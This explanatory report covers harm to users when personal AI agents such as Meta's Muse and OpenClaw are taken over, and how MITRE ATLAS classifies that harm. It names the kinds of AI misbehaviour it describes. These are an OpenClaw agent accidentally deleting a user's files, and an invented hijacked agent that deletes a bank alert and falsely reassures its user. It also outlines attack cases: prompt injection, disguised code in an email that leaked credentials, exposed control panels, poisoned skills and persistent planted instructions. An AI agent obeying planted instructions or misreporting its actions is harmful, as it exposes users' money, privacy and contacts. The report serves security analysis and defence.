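# Harm to users when a personal AI agent is taken over

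## What a personal AI agent can reach and what counts as harm to its user

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person through that person's accounts, files and devices. Besides answering questions as a chatbot does, it can read and reply to mail, and book and pay for flights. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to interpret and produce language. The maker gives the model tools, such as a web browser, links to mail and calendar services, and usually a way to pay. Most agents also have a memory, which consists of notes they keep between sessions and rely on later. Companies tend to market these products as assistants, and the two words are interchangeable.

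A personal AI agent is taken over when someone other than the user decides what it does, either entirely or for one task. The attacker can then use whatever the user gave the agent, so the possible damage depends first on what the user has linked to it.

### What the agents can reach, and how many people use them

Meta released its agent Muse in the United States in September 2026. At the launch, Meta (2026) said that Muse sends email, books travel, fills in web forms and negotiates for the user, and that it keeps working after the user closes the app. Muse runs on a dedicated computer in the cloud, which also stores the data and login details for every service the user connects. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, listed email, calendar, financial, health and fitness, and smart home apps among these services. Users choose how much access Muse gets, so one person may let it only read email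 while another also lets it send email. In one of Meta's examples, Muse recalls the dietary restrictions of a user's friends before it sends out dinner invitations, so it holds personal facts about people who never signed up for it.

The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which drew on internal data, reported that within weeks of the launch more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million were using it in some way. On 21 October, on Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse and that about 25% of them, or some 2.5 million, used it on any given day. More than a quarter of users shopped with it, spending an average of over $200 a purchase. After shopping, the most common links were to services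 such as email and calendar. The gap between setup and daily use matters for security because an agent that its owner seldom opens may still hold its connections until the owner removes them.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed on 29 September with Dots. The Japanese version of its launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes an agent with its own cloud computer that can work around the clock, connect to more than 4,000 apps and learn the user's preferences over time. At first only individual subscribers on the $100-a-month Pro plan could use it. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to the $20 Plus plan and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. A dot, OpenAI's name for a single agent, can now sign in to websites with logins from a password manager, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*. OpenAI's *Bringing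 dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises mostly household uses. For example, a dot can spot an unexpected rise in the internet bill, or notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and start a refund request once the user approves. To notice such things, an agent has to keep reading bills and receipts, even on days when the user has asked for nothing.

It is less clear how many people use Dots. Sina's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿！OpenAI扩大Dots开放范围* (2026) reports that, on the day of the expansion, OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, but both totals are for ChatGPT as a whole. They show how many people Dots might reach, but give little indication of how many have linked a mailbox to it.

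OpenClaw, which comes from outside the big companies, is open-source, so anyone may read and change its code, and self-hosted, so users install and run it themselves. *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026) calls it the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, the site where programmers publish and share code. That growth reflects programmers' interest and is a poor guide to how many people have given OpenClaw their private mail. According to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026), version 2.0 reworked the installation, browser interface, memory and skills, among other parts. Self-hosting gives users more control over where their data is stored, but leaves them with security work that Meta and OpenAI do for their customers.

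### Three routes to takeover

Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and that the agent follows as an instruction. It works because the model receives both the user's request and the material as text, and cannot reliably tell which instructions the user authorised. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. One file contains planted instructions, which lead the agent to read other files and email their contents to the attacker. The researchers thought it unlikely that general-purpose agents could offer reliable guarantees against this as long as both the agents and their defences rely on the current kind of language model. Meta's *Muse Spark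 Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that Muse Spark, the model Meta said Muse ran on at launch, is susceptible to prompt injection when it works as an agent, as are many rival models.

A skill is an add-on, often written by a stranger, that gives an agent a new ability. A malicious skill gets in because the user installs it, expecting it to be useful. Once installed, it may have much of the agent's own access. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, warns that third-party skills and plugins may be vulnerable or malicious, and that the agent may pass sensitive information into them. Even if its author meant no harm, a badly written skill can leak a user's data as thoroughly as a hostile one if somebody else finds the security flaw.

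In the remaining route, the attacker does not need to trick the model. An access token is a stored digital key that lets software use an account without the password, and an agent with ten linked accounts may depend on ten of them. Anyone who copies a token can use that account directly, even when the agent is switched off. The owner of a self-hosted agent gives it orders and changes its settings through a web page called a control panel. If the owner leaves that page open to the internet with no login, a stranger who finds it can give orders too. Injection can also lead to stolen tokens. The Korea Daily's *AI Personal Agents* (2026) describes a test of the agent service Manus, published on 1 October 2026 by Salt Labs, the research team of the security firm Salt Security. The researchers sent one email to a test Gmail account linked to Manus. The agent refused a plain instruction to run the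 code in the email, but ran it when the researchers had disguised it, and they obtained the credentials for the account's Gmail and Google Drive.

Makers have added defences against these harms. Meta runs a separate program, the Sentinel, which must approve anything that Muse sends to the internet, and Muse asks the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Muse can also use passwords and card details without seeing them. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) describe a Wallet feature that likewise gives the agent a substitute payment credential instead of the real card. These measures limit what an attacker can steal. They do less to limit what an attacker can do while controlling the agent, since a substitute card number still buys things once someone approves the purchase. Approval can also fail when tired or overloaded people let unsafe actions through, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues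 point out.

An attacker also does not have to control the whole agent. In one of the safer designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent commits to reading the calendar and writing one email to that address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add another action, but it can change what the email says. The attacker then decides what the boss reads in that email, so the definition of takeover includes control over a single task.

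### How takeover differs from a stolen password

A thief with the password to someone's main mailbox can already do a lot, including resetting the passwords of other accounts, so a hijacked personal agent differs partly in degree. The thief usually starts with one account and has to get past login alerts and requests for a code to reach the others. Someone who takes over a personal agent starts with all the accounts the user has connected to it. The agent can search years of mail for the word "diagnosis" in moments, match the results against the calendar, and write to a friend in the user's usual tone, because its owner set it up to do that kind of work.

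The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre describes how an attacker can put false or hostile notes into an agent's memory, where they influence later sessions. Changing every password does not remove those notes, so it is not enough for recovery. The centre advises organisations to contain the incident, replace the tokens, review who has access and tell those concerned, and a private person would have to do much the same. If the attacker used an account through the agent, access ends when the user regains control of the agent, but a copied token keeps working until it expires or somebody cancels it.

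An attacker who takes over an agent can also exploit the user's trust in it, which a stolen password doesn't offer. Users ask their agents things like whether the rent has been paid because they don't want to check themselves. An attacker who controls the agent's answers therefore controls what the user knows about the attack. Muse's audit trail, which records everything the agent has done and plans to do, gives users another way to check, but it only helps if they look at it.

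### An invented example: Maria

In this fictional example, Maria's agent has access to her mail, messages, files, calendar and a payment account. An attacker takes it over by any of the routes above and controls it for three days.

In that time the attacker uses the agent to copy 4,000 emails, including medical letters. The agent sends 12 messages in Maria's name asking for money, and one friend pays €300. The agent also redirects a €900 payment to the attacker and deletes her bank's alert about it. When Maria asks whether everything is in order, it tells her that it is.

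Criminals have long copied mailboxes, asked victims' friends for money and diverted payments. Here, the attacker did all of this by controlling one agent, and Maria relied on that same agent to find out about it.

### Flaw, exposure, takeover and realised harm

News about agents often runs four different things together, and the differences decide how much a given report proves.

A flaw is a weakness in the product that somebody could use. Muse Spark's susceptibility to prompt injection is a flaw whether or not anyone has ever attacked a Muse user. An exposure is a state in which an attacker could read data or use an account, even if nobody did. Suppose a man links OpenClaw to his mailbox and leaves the control panel open to the internet for a month. His mail was exposed for that month. Sometimes nobody can tell whether a stranger read it, because reading mail need not change anything and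 he may have kept no logs. The lack of any record of access is therefore only weak evidence that nobody read his mail.

An agent has been taken over only if somebody has gained control of it. The Manus test met that condition because the researchers' code ran and the credentials leaked. The account was a test account, so no member of the public lost anything, and nobody reported any realised harm, meaning a loss or injury that a person has suffered. The Korea Daily covered the result in an article that mainly warned about Muse and Instinct, a rival agent from an American startup, although the experiment targeted neither. The test is good evidence that an email could take over one agent in October 2026, and some evidence that similar agents have similar weaknesses. It provides no evidence about how many people have been harmed.

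An agent can also harm its user without being taken over. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Losing the files was a real harm, but Axios presents the episode as an accident, and nobody else was directing the agent. The Manus credentials case was an attack with no victim, so a tally of agent incidents that included both would combine two different kinds of event.

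Maria's case clearly includes exposure, takeover and realised harm. There must also have been a flaw, since something let the attacker in. Her mail was exposed from the moment the attacker could reach it. The takeover lasted three days. The €900 and the €300 are realised harms. The medical letters are harder to classify because a stranger has copied them, which goes beyond exposure, but nobody has so far used them against her.

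### Citron and Solove's seven harm types

The most useful vocabulary for describing the kinds of loss a person has suffered comes from privacy law. In "Privacy Harms", the American law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove (2022) responded to US judges often dismissing privacy claims because the person suing cannot show a harm that the court recognises. The article sorts the harms caused by privacy violations into seven types. An earlier draft had more headings, but Solove explained on his blog that readers had found it unwieldy, with many categories that seemed to overlap. The agent examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the article.

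| Harm type | What it covers | Example after an agent takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Bodily injury, or a raised risk of it | An attacker copies a woman's address and calendar and passes them to a violent former partner |
| Economic | Loss of money, or a raised risk of fraud | The agent pays a false invoice from the user's account |
| Reputational | Damage to a person's standing with others | The agent sends insults to the user's clients from the user's own address |
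| Psychological | Emotional distress, and disturbance of a person's time and peace | A user learns that a stranger has read years of private letters |
| Autonomy | Loss of free and informed choice | The agent hides cheaper offers and steers the user to the attacker's shop |
| Discrimination | Unfair or unequal treatment that follows from a privacy violation | A leaked letter about a disability reaches an employer, who dismisses the user |
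| Relationship | Damage to trust and closeness between people | The agent forwards what the user wrote about a sister to that sister |

Two of the types have subdivisions that matter for agents. Psychological harm splits into emotional distress and disturbance. The Open University's teaching page *Privacy Harms* defines distress as reactions such as anger, embarrassment, fear or anxiety, and disturbance as a violation that takes time or energy or is otherwise a nuisance, such as spam calls. A user who spends a weekend cancelling tokens and phoning the bank has suffered disturbance. This seldom makes the news, but it probably happens to nearly everyone who discovers a takeover.

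Citron and Solove divide autonomy harm into six kinds: coercion, manipulation, failure to inform, thwarted expectations, lack of control, and chilling effects, in which people stop exercising a right because they fear the consequences. Autonomy harm is the type that fits agents most closely. Users learn much of what they know about their bills, appointments and messages through the agent, so an attacker who controls it can shape their decisions without taking money. Autonomy harm is also the hardest type to prove, since the user may never learn which choice the attacker took away.

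The typology sorts losses by kind but does not by itself separate a loss that has occurred from one that might. In explaining it, the reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates physical harm with the increased danger that follows when someone recklessly publishes a controversial person's details, and economic harm with the increased risk of identity theft after personal data is stolen. There is a sound legal reason to count risk, because stolen data may surface years later, when the victim can no longer trace it to its source, and a court that waits for the loss will often wait too long. But anyone describing an incident needs the distinction, because if a raised risk and an emptied account are both recorded as "economic harm", a reader cannot tell whether anybody lost money. A workable description states the harm type and, separately, whether a person suffered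 it.

The list may also be too short. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) compared it with people's own accounts of privacy incidents and found harms it did not cover, such as a loss of psychological safety. The same seems likely to be true for agents. Someone who learns that a stranger was controlling their household assistant may still feel watched long after their accounts are secure, and neither "distress" at the event nor "disturbance" quite describes that.

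Maria's three days involved several of the harms on the list, and they fell on different people. Of the €1,200 lost, €900 is an economic harm to Maria, at least until a bank returns it, and €300 is an economic harm to her friend, a third party, meaning someone other than the user whom the takeover affects. All 12 messages carried Maria's name, so the 11 that raised no money may still have harmed her reputation or her relationships with the people who read them. The harm is reputational if those people now think she is dishonest, and it is relationship harm if they are only wary of her messages.

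The deleted alert and the false reassurance are autonomy harms. They took away Maria's chance to call the bank while a call might have stopped the payment, so they may also have made the economic harm permanent. She believed for three days that nothing was wrong, so her distress began only when she found out, after the takeover had ended. A report that stops at the attacker's last action will leave out that distress.

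Through the 4,000 emails, Maria has lost control over who knows her medical history, which already counts as an autonomy harm on Citron and Solove's list. She would suffer discrimination only if the letters reached someone who treated her worse because of them. The facts don't show that this happened, or that she was physically harmed. Other people wrote many of the emails, and they have lost some privacy through an agent they may not have known she had. The kind of harm is a separate question from whether a law requires anyone to tell Maria or those correspondents, and from how severe the incident would rate on a formal scale.

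## The exposed OpenClaw control panels and MITRE's "User Harm" category

In January 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security-testing company Dvuln, found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks* (Constantinescu, 2026) describes them as live administrative panels, so a stranger who opened one could reach a working agent and any accounts its owner had linked. MITRE, a non-profit that does security research for the US government, later recorded the case in a public catalogue and tagged it with the category "User Harm".

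The software changed its name twice around that time, and accounts of the case use all three names. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that Peter Steinberger released it as Clawdbot and renamed it Moltbot on 27 January at the request of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reports that he settled on the name OpenClaw a few days later.

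### What O'Reilly did and what he could have done

By default, OpenClaw's panel can be opened only on the computer that runs the agent. Owners who want to reach it from elsewhere are supposed to use an encrypted connection, but some put the panel directly on the public internet. O'Reilly found these panels with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Some had no login. Others had a login he could bypass because their owners had misconfigured the proxy, a program that passes outside traffic to the panel.

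MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue in question, breaks the case into ten steps. The first seven are things O'Reilly did:

- He found hundreds of panels and got into some of them, including some that had a login.
- He read keys that the agents stored as plain text in their settings. They included keys for Anthropic's models, Telegram, Slack and Signal.
- He gave orders through the chat window, and the agent showed him its standing instructions and further stored secrets.
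- He got the agent to run commands on the machine. At least once it did so with full administrator rights inside its container, a walled-off part of the computer.

The last three steps are things O'Reilly said he could have done with this access:

- He could have copied whole conversation histories, including shared files, from the connected messaging services.
- He could have changed or deleted messages in the user's chat history with the agent.
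- He could have sent messages to other people as the user.

The plausibility of the second list depends on which key an attacker holds. A Signal linking code lets an attacker add a device to a person's account and write to their contacts under their name. A Telegram bot token is weaker because it controls a bot account, usually the one the owner uses to talk to the agent. A thief could therefore more easily pose as the agent to the owner than as the owner to friends, and probably couldn't read the owner's other Telegram conversations. MITRE describes the stolen tokens as opening entire private histories in any connected app, which is likely too broad for some of the keys O'Reilly found.

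An Anthropic key mainly lets its holder use the company's models at the owner's expense. MITRE links these keys to altering chat history, which is puzzling because the agent keeps that history on the owner's machine, where the open panel would give more direct access to it. The case includes no step in which a thief runs up a bill. In an earlier ATLAS case, in which criminals stole access to cloud AI services, MITRE estimated that such use could cost victims thousands of dollars a day. A private person with a spending limit would lose far less, but running up a bill is still the most straightforward way to cause a financial loss with one of these keys.

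It is hard to tell how many people were at risk, because the published counts measure different things. O'Reilly told the journalist Connor Jones that eight of the panels he had examined by hand had no login and the rest had varying levels of protection (quoted in the blog post *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)*, 2026). The University of Hong Kong's alert *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable* puts the number without a login at more than 900. Censys, a company that scans the internet, reports 21,639 panels as of 31 January in *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026), but it searched for the title of the panel's web page, which a panel can display even if it then asks for a password.

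Eight is the best-supported count of panels that anyone could have used, but it is a minimum because O'Reilly checked only some of what he found. The Censys total indicates how many owners had ignored the default, but gives little idea of how many had also linked a private mailbox or messaging account. Both counts predate version 2.0, so neither describes OpenClaw as it is now.

The badly configured proxy was a flaw, and everyone with an unprotected panel was exposed. O'Reilly also took over at least one agent, which carried out his commands instead of its owner's. It is less clear whether anyone suffered a realised harm. O'Reilly could see strangers' keys, and an owner who learned of this would have had to replace them all, which is at least a nuisance. MITRE records no further loss and has no information on whether someone with worse intentions had found the same panels first, though anyone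 could have run the same search.

O'Reilly saw a wider problem than careless owners. Computer security relies on keeping programs apart and giving each one as little access as possible, and Scientific American quotes him as saying that "AI agents tear all of that down by design". An agent has to read messages, hold keys and run commands to be useful. A login on every panel would have kept him out, but anyone who got in another way would have found the same things.

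### How ATLAS divides up the case

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE writes each case as a chain of techniques, such as prompt injection or searching for stored passwords, and assigns every step to one of 16 tactics, which describe the attacker's goal at that point. The tactics include Exfiltration, which means getting data out, and Impact, which covers manipulation, disruption and destruction. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counted 33 cases in the catalogue in September 2025, and by July 2026 there were more than 60.

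The format suits a security team that wants to know where it could have stopped an attack, but is less suited to working out what happened to the victim. MITRE put the possible copying of conversations under Exfiltration and the possible altering of chat history under Defense Evasion, since an attacker might alter the history to avoid being caught. Only sending messages as the user came under Impact, with the label User Harm.

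All three of O'Reilly's possibilities would harm the owner. If a stranger has the owner's private conversations, the owner has lost privacy even if the stranger never sends a message. Altered chat history is an autonomy harm in Citron and Solove's sense, because an owner who checks the chat to see what the agent has done would get a false answer, as Maria did. Anyone who searches ATLAS for harm to users will find only one of the three.

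MITRE also classes each case as an incident or an exercise, and it classes this one as an exercise. That fits O'Reilly's purpose, which was to find weaknesses and warn people about them. But the label obscures the fact that he read keys on other people's installations, whereas the researchers who tested Manus attacked an account they had set up themselves. A hostile stranger could have done the same things as O'Reilly, and MITRE would then presumably have classed the case as an incident. Because the distinction depends on the attacker's intentions, it is a poor guide to whether anyone was hurt.

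### The External Harms entry

User Harm is one of five subdivisions of a broader ATLAS entry, External Harms (AML.T0048). MITRE's *External Harms* defines these as harms that occur outside the compromised system and may affect an organisation, its users or the general public.

| Subdivision | What it covers | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Harm | Loss of money or property through theft, fraud, forgery or pressure to pay | The kind of loss |
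| Reputational Harm | Damage to how the public sees and trusts organisations | The kind of loss and who suffers it |
| Societal Harm | Harmful outcomes that reach the general public or a vulnerable group | Who suffers |
| User Harm | Several kinds of harm, including financial and reputational, to individuals | Who suffers |
| AI Intellectual Property Theft | Theft of models, training data and similar assets from their owner | What the attacker takes |

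MITRE's *User Harm* defines the fourth, AML.T0048.003, as harms "directed at or felt by individual victims of the attack" rather than organisation-level harms. The label therefore depends on who is harmed, whatever the harm is. An emptied bank account and a leaked diary both count if they belong to a private person.

The category is useful because a company usually counts its own losses from an attack and may leave out its customers' losses. ATLAS includes a demonstration against Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, in which a researcher used a shared document to make the chatbot send a user's conversation to the researcher's script on a Google-owned domain. Google lost no money or models, but the user would have suffered, and MITRE recorded the step as User Harm because it violated the user's privacy. Without that entry, the case would have ended when the data left Bard.

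User Harm also covers damage to an individual's reputation. MITRE's *Reputational Harm* names false impersonation as an example but limits the harm to organisations. If an attacker had used one of O'Reilly's keys to send insults to a woman's friends in her name, the damage to her standing would have counted as User Harm but not as *Reputational Harm*.

### Problems with User Harm as a record

The first difficulty is that the categories overlap. MITRE's *Financial Harm* covers the loss of money or property and does not limit the victim to organisations, so Maria's missing €900 fits both that entry and *User Harm*. MITRE itself has put harms to the same person under both categories. AIKatz, a demonstration against desktop chatbot programs, showed that someone with access to a victim's computer could take the login token and use the chatbot as the victim. MITRE listed the victim's possible extra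 charges under *Financial Harm* and the possible reading of the victim's chats under *User Harm*.

MITRE doesn't apply the User Harm label to some other cases in which individuals were harmed. Storm-2139, a criminal group that Microsoft took to court, used stolen customer keys to sell access to an AI image service, and its customers made sexual images of celebrities and others. MITRE records the account holders' losses as Financial Harm and the harm to the people in the pictures as Societal Harm. It also uses Financial Harm for a case in which a criminal used a faked video to open a financial account in a victim's name. Counting only the cases labelled User Harm would therefore understate how many involved harm to individuals, even within ATLAS.

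The two conversation cases are inconsistent in a different way. In the Bard case, MITRE lists one step for the exfiltration of the conversation and another, labelled User Harm, for the resulting loss of privacy. In the OpenClaw case, the possible copying of far more conversations gets only the Exfiltration step. Nothing in the definition explains the difference. Most likely, whoever wrote up the second case had already used User Harm for impersonation and saw no need to repeat it. If so, the label is only a rough guide to what victims faced, because it also depends on how MITRE's staff wrote up the case.

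User Harm also has no grades of severity. One embarrassing message and the loss of a person's savings would receive the same label, and MITRE does not list the number of people affected. Techniques in ATLAS do have a "maturity" level, which MITRE defines as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. The lowest level, Feasible, means that the technique has worked in research, and the highest, Realized, means that real attackers have used it. User Harm is rated Realized, but that rating applies to the category across the whole catalogue, and the OpenClaw step that MITRE labelled User Harm begins with what the researcher "could have" done. A reader who sees both labels could easily conclude that people were impersonated in O'Reilly's case, but it has no victims on record.

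The strangest use of the label is in a case about copying a company's model. Anthropic found that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude some 16 million queries and had trained their own models on the answers. The main loss was Anthropic's, which MITRE recorded as AI Intellectual Property Theft. MITRE also added User Harm, reasoning that the new models lack Claude's safeguards and might expose their users to harmful output. No Claude user lost anything. The supposed victims are unidentified people who might later use the new models, and their situation has very little in common with that of someone whose messages are read by a stranger.

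It would help to keep the User Harm label for cases with an identifiable person or group and to record the kind of loss separately. The exposed panels case would then list a privacy loss and an impersonation, both marked as possible. Financial Harm could also apply to the same person, and no one would have to choose between the two categories.

It is still unclear who counts as a user. The definition of User Harm refers to individual victims, which would include a friend tricked into sending money by a fake message. But the parent entry describes these victims as the organisation's users, and the friend may never have used the agent. MITRE's *Societal Harm* doesn't fit either, because it concerns the general public and vulnerable groups. MITRE could settle this by adding third parties to the definition of User Harm.

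### MITRE's OpenClaw investigation

On 9 February 2026 MITRE published a short investigation of OpenClaw. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) presented it as a way to find the techniques attackers depend on most, so that defenders know what to block first. MITRE (2026) summarised four cases from ten days. The first two were O'Reilly's panels and his test of a poisoned skill. In the third, once a user clicked a malicious link, researchers could steal the key to the agent's control system, switch off its requests for confirmation and run commands on the computer itself. In the fourth, the security company HiddenLayer used a web page to plant lasting instructions in an agent, which then fetched new orders from the researchers' server.

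All four cases could have ended with a stranger controlling somebody's agent, but each ends differently in MITRE's catalogue. The panels case ends with User Harm. The poisoned skill case has only the general External Harms entry, with a note that the researcher caused no harm. HiddenLayer's case ends with an impact on the agent, which can no longer be trusted to do what its user intends. The malicious link case has no impact step, because MITRE stopped the chain where the researchers' commands ran. An owner would have had much the same reasons to worry in each case, but only the panels case lists harm to the user under Impact.

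The investigation's summary table lists only one impact, the destruction of data through the agent's tools. MITRE rated this technique Demonstrated, one level below Realized, and pointed to OpenClaw's lack of an approval step before destructive actions. The danger is real, since Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent accidentally deleted some of her data, but none of the four case summaries describes anyone destroying data. The table also omits impersonation, the harm to users that MITRE had recorded in the panels case three days earlier.

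The table omits User Harm partly because MITRE limited it to emerging techniques that it considered particular to OpenClaw, and User Harm had been in ATLAS since 2023. The table has rows for stolen credentials and for getting data out through the agent's tools, which cover how an attacker would obtain private messages, but it leaves out the resulting harm to their owner. Someone who read only the investigation would learn that an agent might delete their files, but would have to infer from the technical rows that it might also write to their family.

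### OpenClaw's own list of impacts

OpenClaw's developers publish a threat model, a list of ways to attack the software, with the existing protections and the remaining risk. It follows ATLAS's tactics. It lists three threats under *Impact (AML.TA0011)*, and the last column here adds an example of what each could mean for an owner.

| Threat | Remaining risk | Possible result for the owner |
|---|---|---|
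| Unauthorised command execution | Critical | A stranger changes or deletes files on the owner's computer |
| Resource exhaustion | High | The owner gets a large bill, or the agent stops working |
| Reputation damage | Medium | Offensive messages reach the owner's clients |

This list is closer to an owner's concerns than MITRE's single row, and it includes grades, though these are based mostly on the protections against each threat. Command execution is critical because an attacker may reach the whole computer if the owner has switched off the sandbox, the barrier that confines the agent's commands. Resource exhaustion is high because OpenClaw does not limit how many messages one sender can submit. Reputation damage is medium because the companies that supply the language models filter their output, though imperfectly. Reputation damage is thus rated below resource exhaustion, even though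 a message that loses a self-employed person a major client could easily be worse than an evening of wasted model credit.

The description of reputation damage is also narrow. The developers define the threat as an attacker making the agent send harmful or offensive content, and recommend better filtering of what it sends. A filter may well stop abusive messages, but it would be much less likely to stop the 12 messages from Maria's agent, because a polite request to borrow money looks like something she might have written, and a filter that checks only the text can't detect that someone else is asking.

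All three threats on OpenClaw's impact page have the same ATLAS code, for an entry called Erode AI Model Integrity. In another case, MITRE uses this entry for a model that an attacker has altered to give plausible but incorrect answers. The entry fits none of the three threats well. For example, a user whose credit an attacker has spent has lost money, but the model may have been working perfectly. Because the developers did not use External Harms here, User Harm does not appear on the page, even though two of the three threats would directly harm the agent's owner.

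The page also has no entry for the loss of privacy. ATLAS classes the theft of messages under Exfiltration, so its absence from a page on impact does not mean the developers overlooked it. But this scheme makes it easy to treat the theft as finished once the data has left, when the worst harm to the owner may come later, when someone uses what they read. The same is true for the people who had written to the owner on Signal, who could not have secured the control panel themselves.

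## Meta's Muse and the loss of privacy

Meta hosts Muse's agents itself, so users can't leave their own control panels open, as the owners in O'Reilly's case did. Between the launch on 8 September 2026 and late November, outside researchers reported four ways for a stranger to access what people had told or given Muse. In one of the four cases, the researchers opened real users' conversations. None of the reports identifies a user whose data a criminal exploited, so most of the privacy losses are only possible. Lawyers disagree about whether a possible loss is a harm.

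### Flaws in the Mac app and the cloud machine

On 21 September Patrick Wardle, a security researcher formerly at the US National Security Agency, disclosed a zero-day (a flaw with no fix yet) in Muse's Mac app. Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, explains that an undocumented setting controlled where the app sent a user's speech to be transcribed. Malware already running on the Mac could change that setting without special permission and capture the access token that controls the agent. Wardle used a hijacked session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona and make it scan for nearby Bluetooth devices. The app can also read local files, Messages, Notes and Calendar with the user's permission, so a thief with the token could perhaps have requested those too.

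Meta removed the setting within a day. David Singleton, who works on AI at Meta, pointed out that attackers couldn't use the flaw remotely because they first needed a program on the victim's Mac. Wardle replied, in effect, that this is easy to arrange, because criminals often trick people into pasting a command that installs one. Malware on a Mac can harm its owner without Muse, but Muse extended the attacker's reach beyond the Mac to the owner's phone and whereabouts. Columbus reports a demonstration and a patch, but no victims.

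The next report, four days later, concerned a way into a user's virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud that holds one person's emails, files and other data. An outside researcher had told Meta about it through the programme that pays people for reporting flaws. *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune about The Information's reading of an internal incident report, gives Meta's initial rating as SEV-2. That is the third-highest of five levels, and Meta typically uses it for incidents with significant impact. Reuters mentions no misuse, and Meta did not immediately respond to its request for comment.

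Reuters reported one change, a clearer safety warning inside the app. The warning may persuade some people to link fewer accounts, which would limit what a later intruder could read. It does little for people who have already linked all their accounts, and they can't tell from it whether the flaw is still there. Meta may well have fixed the flaw too, but Reuters didn't report a fix.

Both flaws threatened one user at a time. Before the launch, Meta's engineers had found potentially much worse ones. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) describes several ways for a Muse agent to break out of its virtual machine and reach the underlying server or other users' machines. According to a source inside Meta and internal documents, at least one could have let an ordinary Muse user read sensitive internal Meta databases. Meta pays up to $300,000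 for a report of such an escape, its highest listed reward.

According to an internal post, the repairs began on 27 August and took a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of the work probably continued after the first customers had linked their accounts. The engineers restricted what the agents could reach inside Meta's network. Koebler's source called some of the protections "half-baked" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. This is one anonymous person's account of colleagues' opinions, and the source did not report that a breach had happened. Koebler also notes that a rush of repairs is not necessarily unusual before a big launch, but the post confirms that the escapes were serious enough for several teams to work weekends.

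### Conversations that anyone could open

In October the security firm Claroc read private Muse conversations without breaking into anything. When a user shared a conversation, Muse made a web page that anyone with the link could open. The link contained the conversation's title and a random code too long to guess, but Muse put both in the hostname, the part of a web address that a browser looks up in DNS, the internet's directory, before loading the page. Some companies archive these lookups and sell access to them, mainly to help investigators trace attacks. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) reports that Claroc searched one such archive for Muse's domain and got more than 6,800 hostnames, from which it could rebuild the links.

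The 6,800 figure counts links, and nobody knows how many led to anything sensitive. Claroc opened a few hundred of the pages and found most unremarkable. It described six exceptions, withholding all names. The last column of the table is inferred from those descriptions.

| Shared page | What a stranger could learn | Whose privacy, besides the user's |
|---|---|---|
| To-do list | A bank's fraud warning, part of an account number and details of transactions | Possibly nobody's |
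| Loan application | How much a small-business owner wanted to borrow | Possibly nobody's |
| Property investor's report | Addresses, mortgage amounts, income and returns | Perhaps the tenants' |
| Revenue review | A marketing company's figures, meant for its chief executive | The company's, and perhaps its clients' |
| Notes for a recruitment call | That a candidate was about to talk to an AI lab, and when | The lab's internal contact |
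| Holiday calendar | When each of dozens of employees would be away | The employees' |

Claroc found no evidence that anyone had misused the pages but, according to TechSpot, could not establish whether anyone else had found them. Any customer of the archive could have run the same search, and the owner of a page that opens without a login gets no sign that a stranger has read it. Meta's server records might show whether anyone else opened the pages.

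Claroc reported its findings to Meta on 8 October and published them on the 18th. Meta suspended sharing only after journalists asked about it, according to *Meta Muse* (Cornelißen, 2026). On 20 October, none of 40 previously working links opened. But the titles remain in the DNS archives, and a title such as "loan application" with a firm's name attached reveals a good deal by itself. Claroc also found more than 75 Muse pages saved on urlscan.io, a public website-scanning service, and Meta can't delete those copies by closing its own links.

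Nobody took over an agent in this case. Someone reading the holiday calendar could not send email as the person who had shared it, plant a false note in the agent's memory or see anything the user had not put on the page. Changing a password or cancelling a token, the usual remedies for a takeover, would not have made the page private. An exposure gives an intruder much less power over each person than a takeover does, but it can affect many more people. An attacker has to take over Muse agents one by one, whereas a single search returned thousands of conversations.

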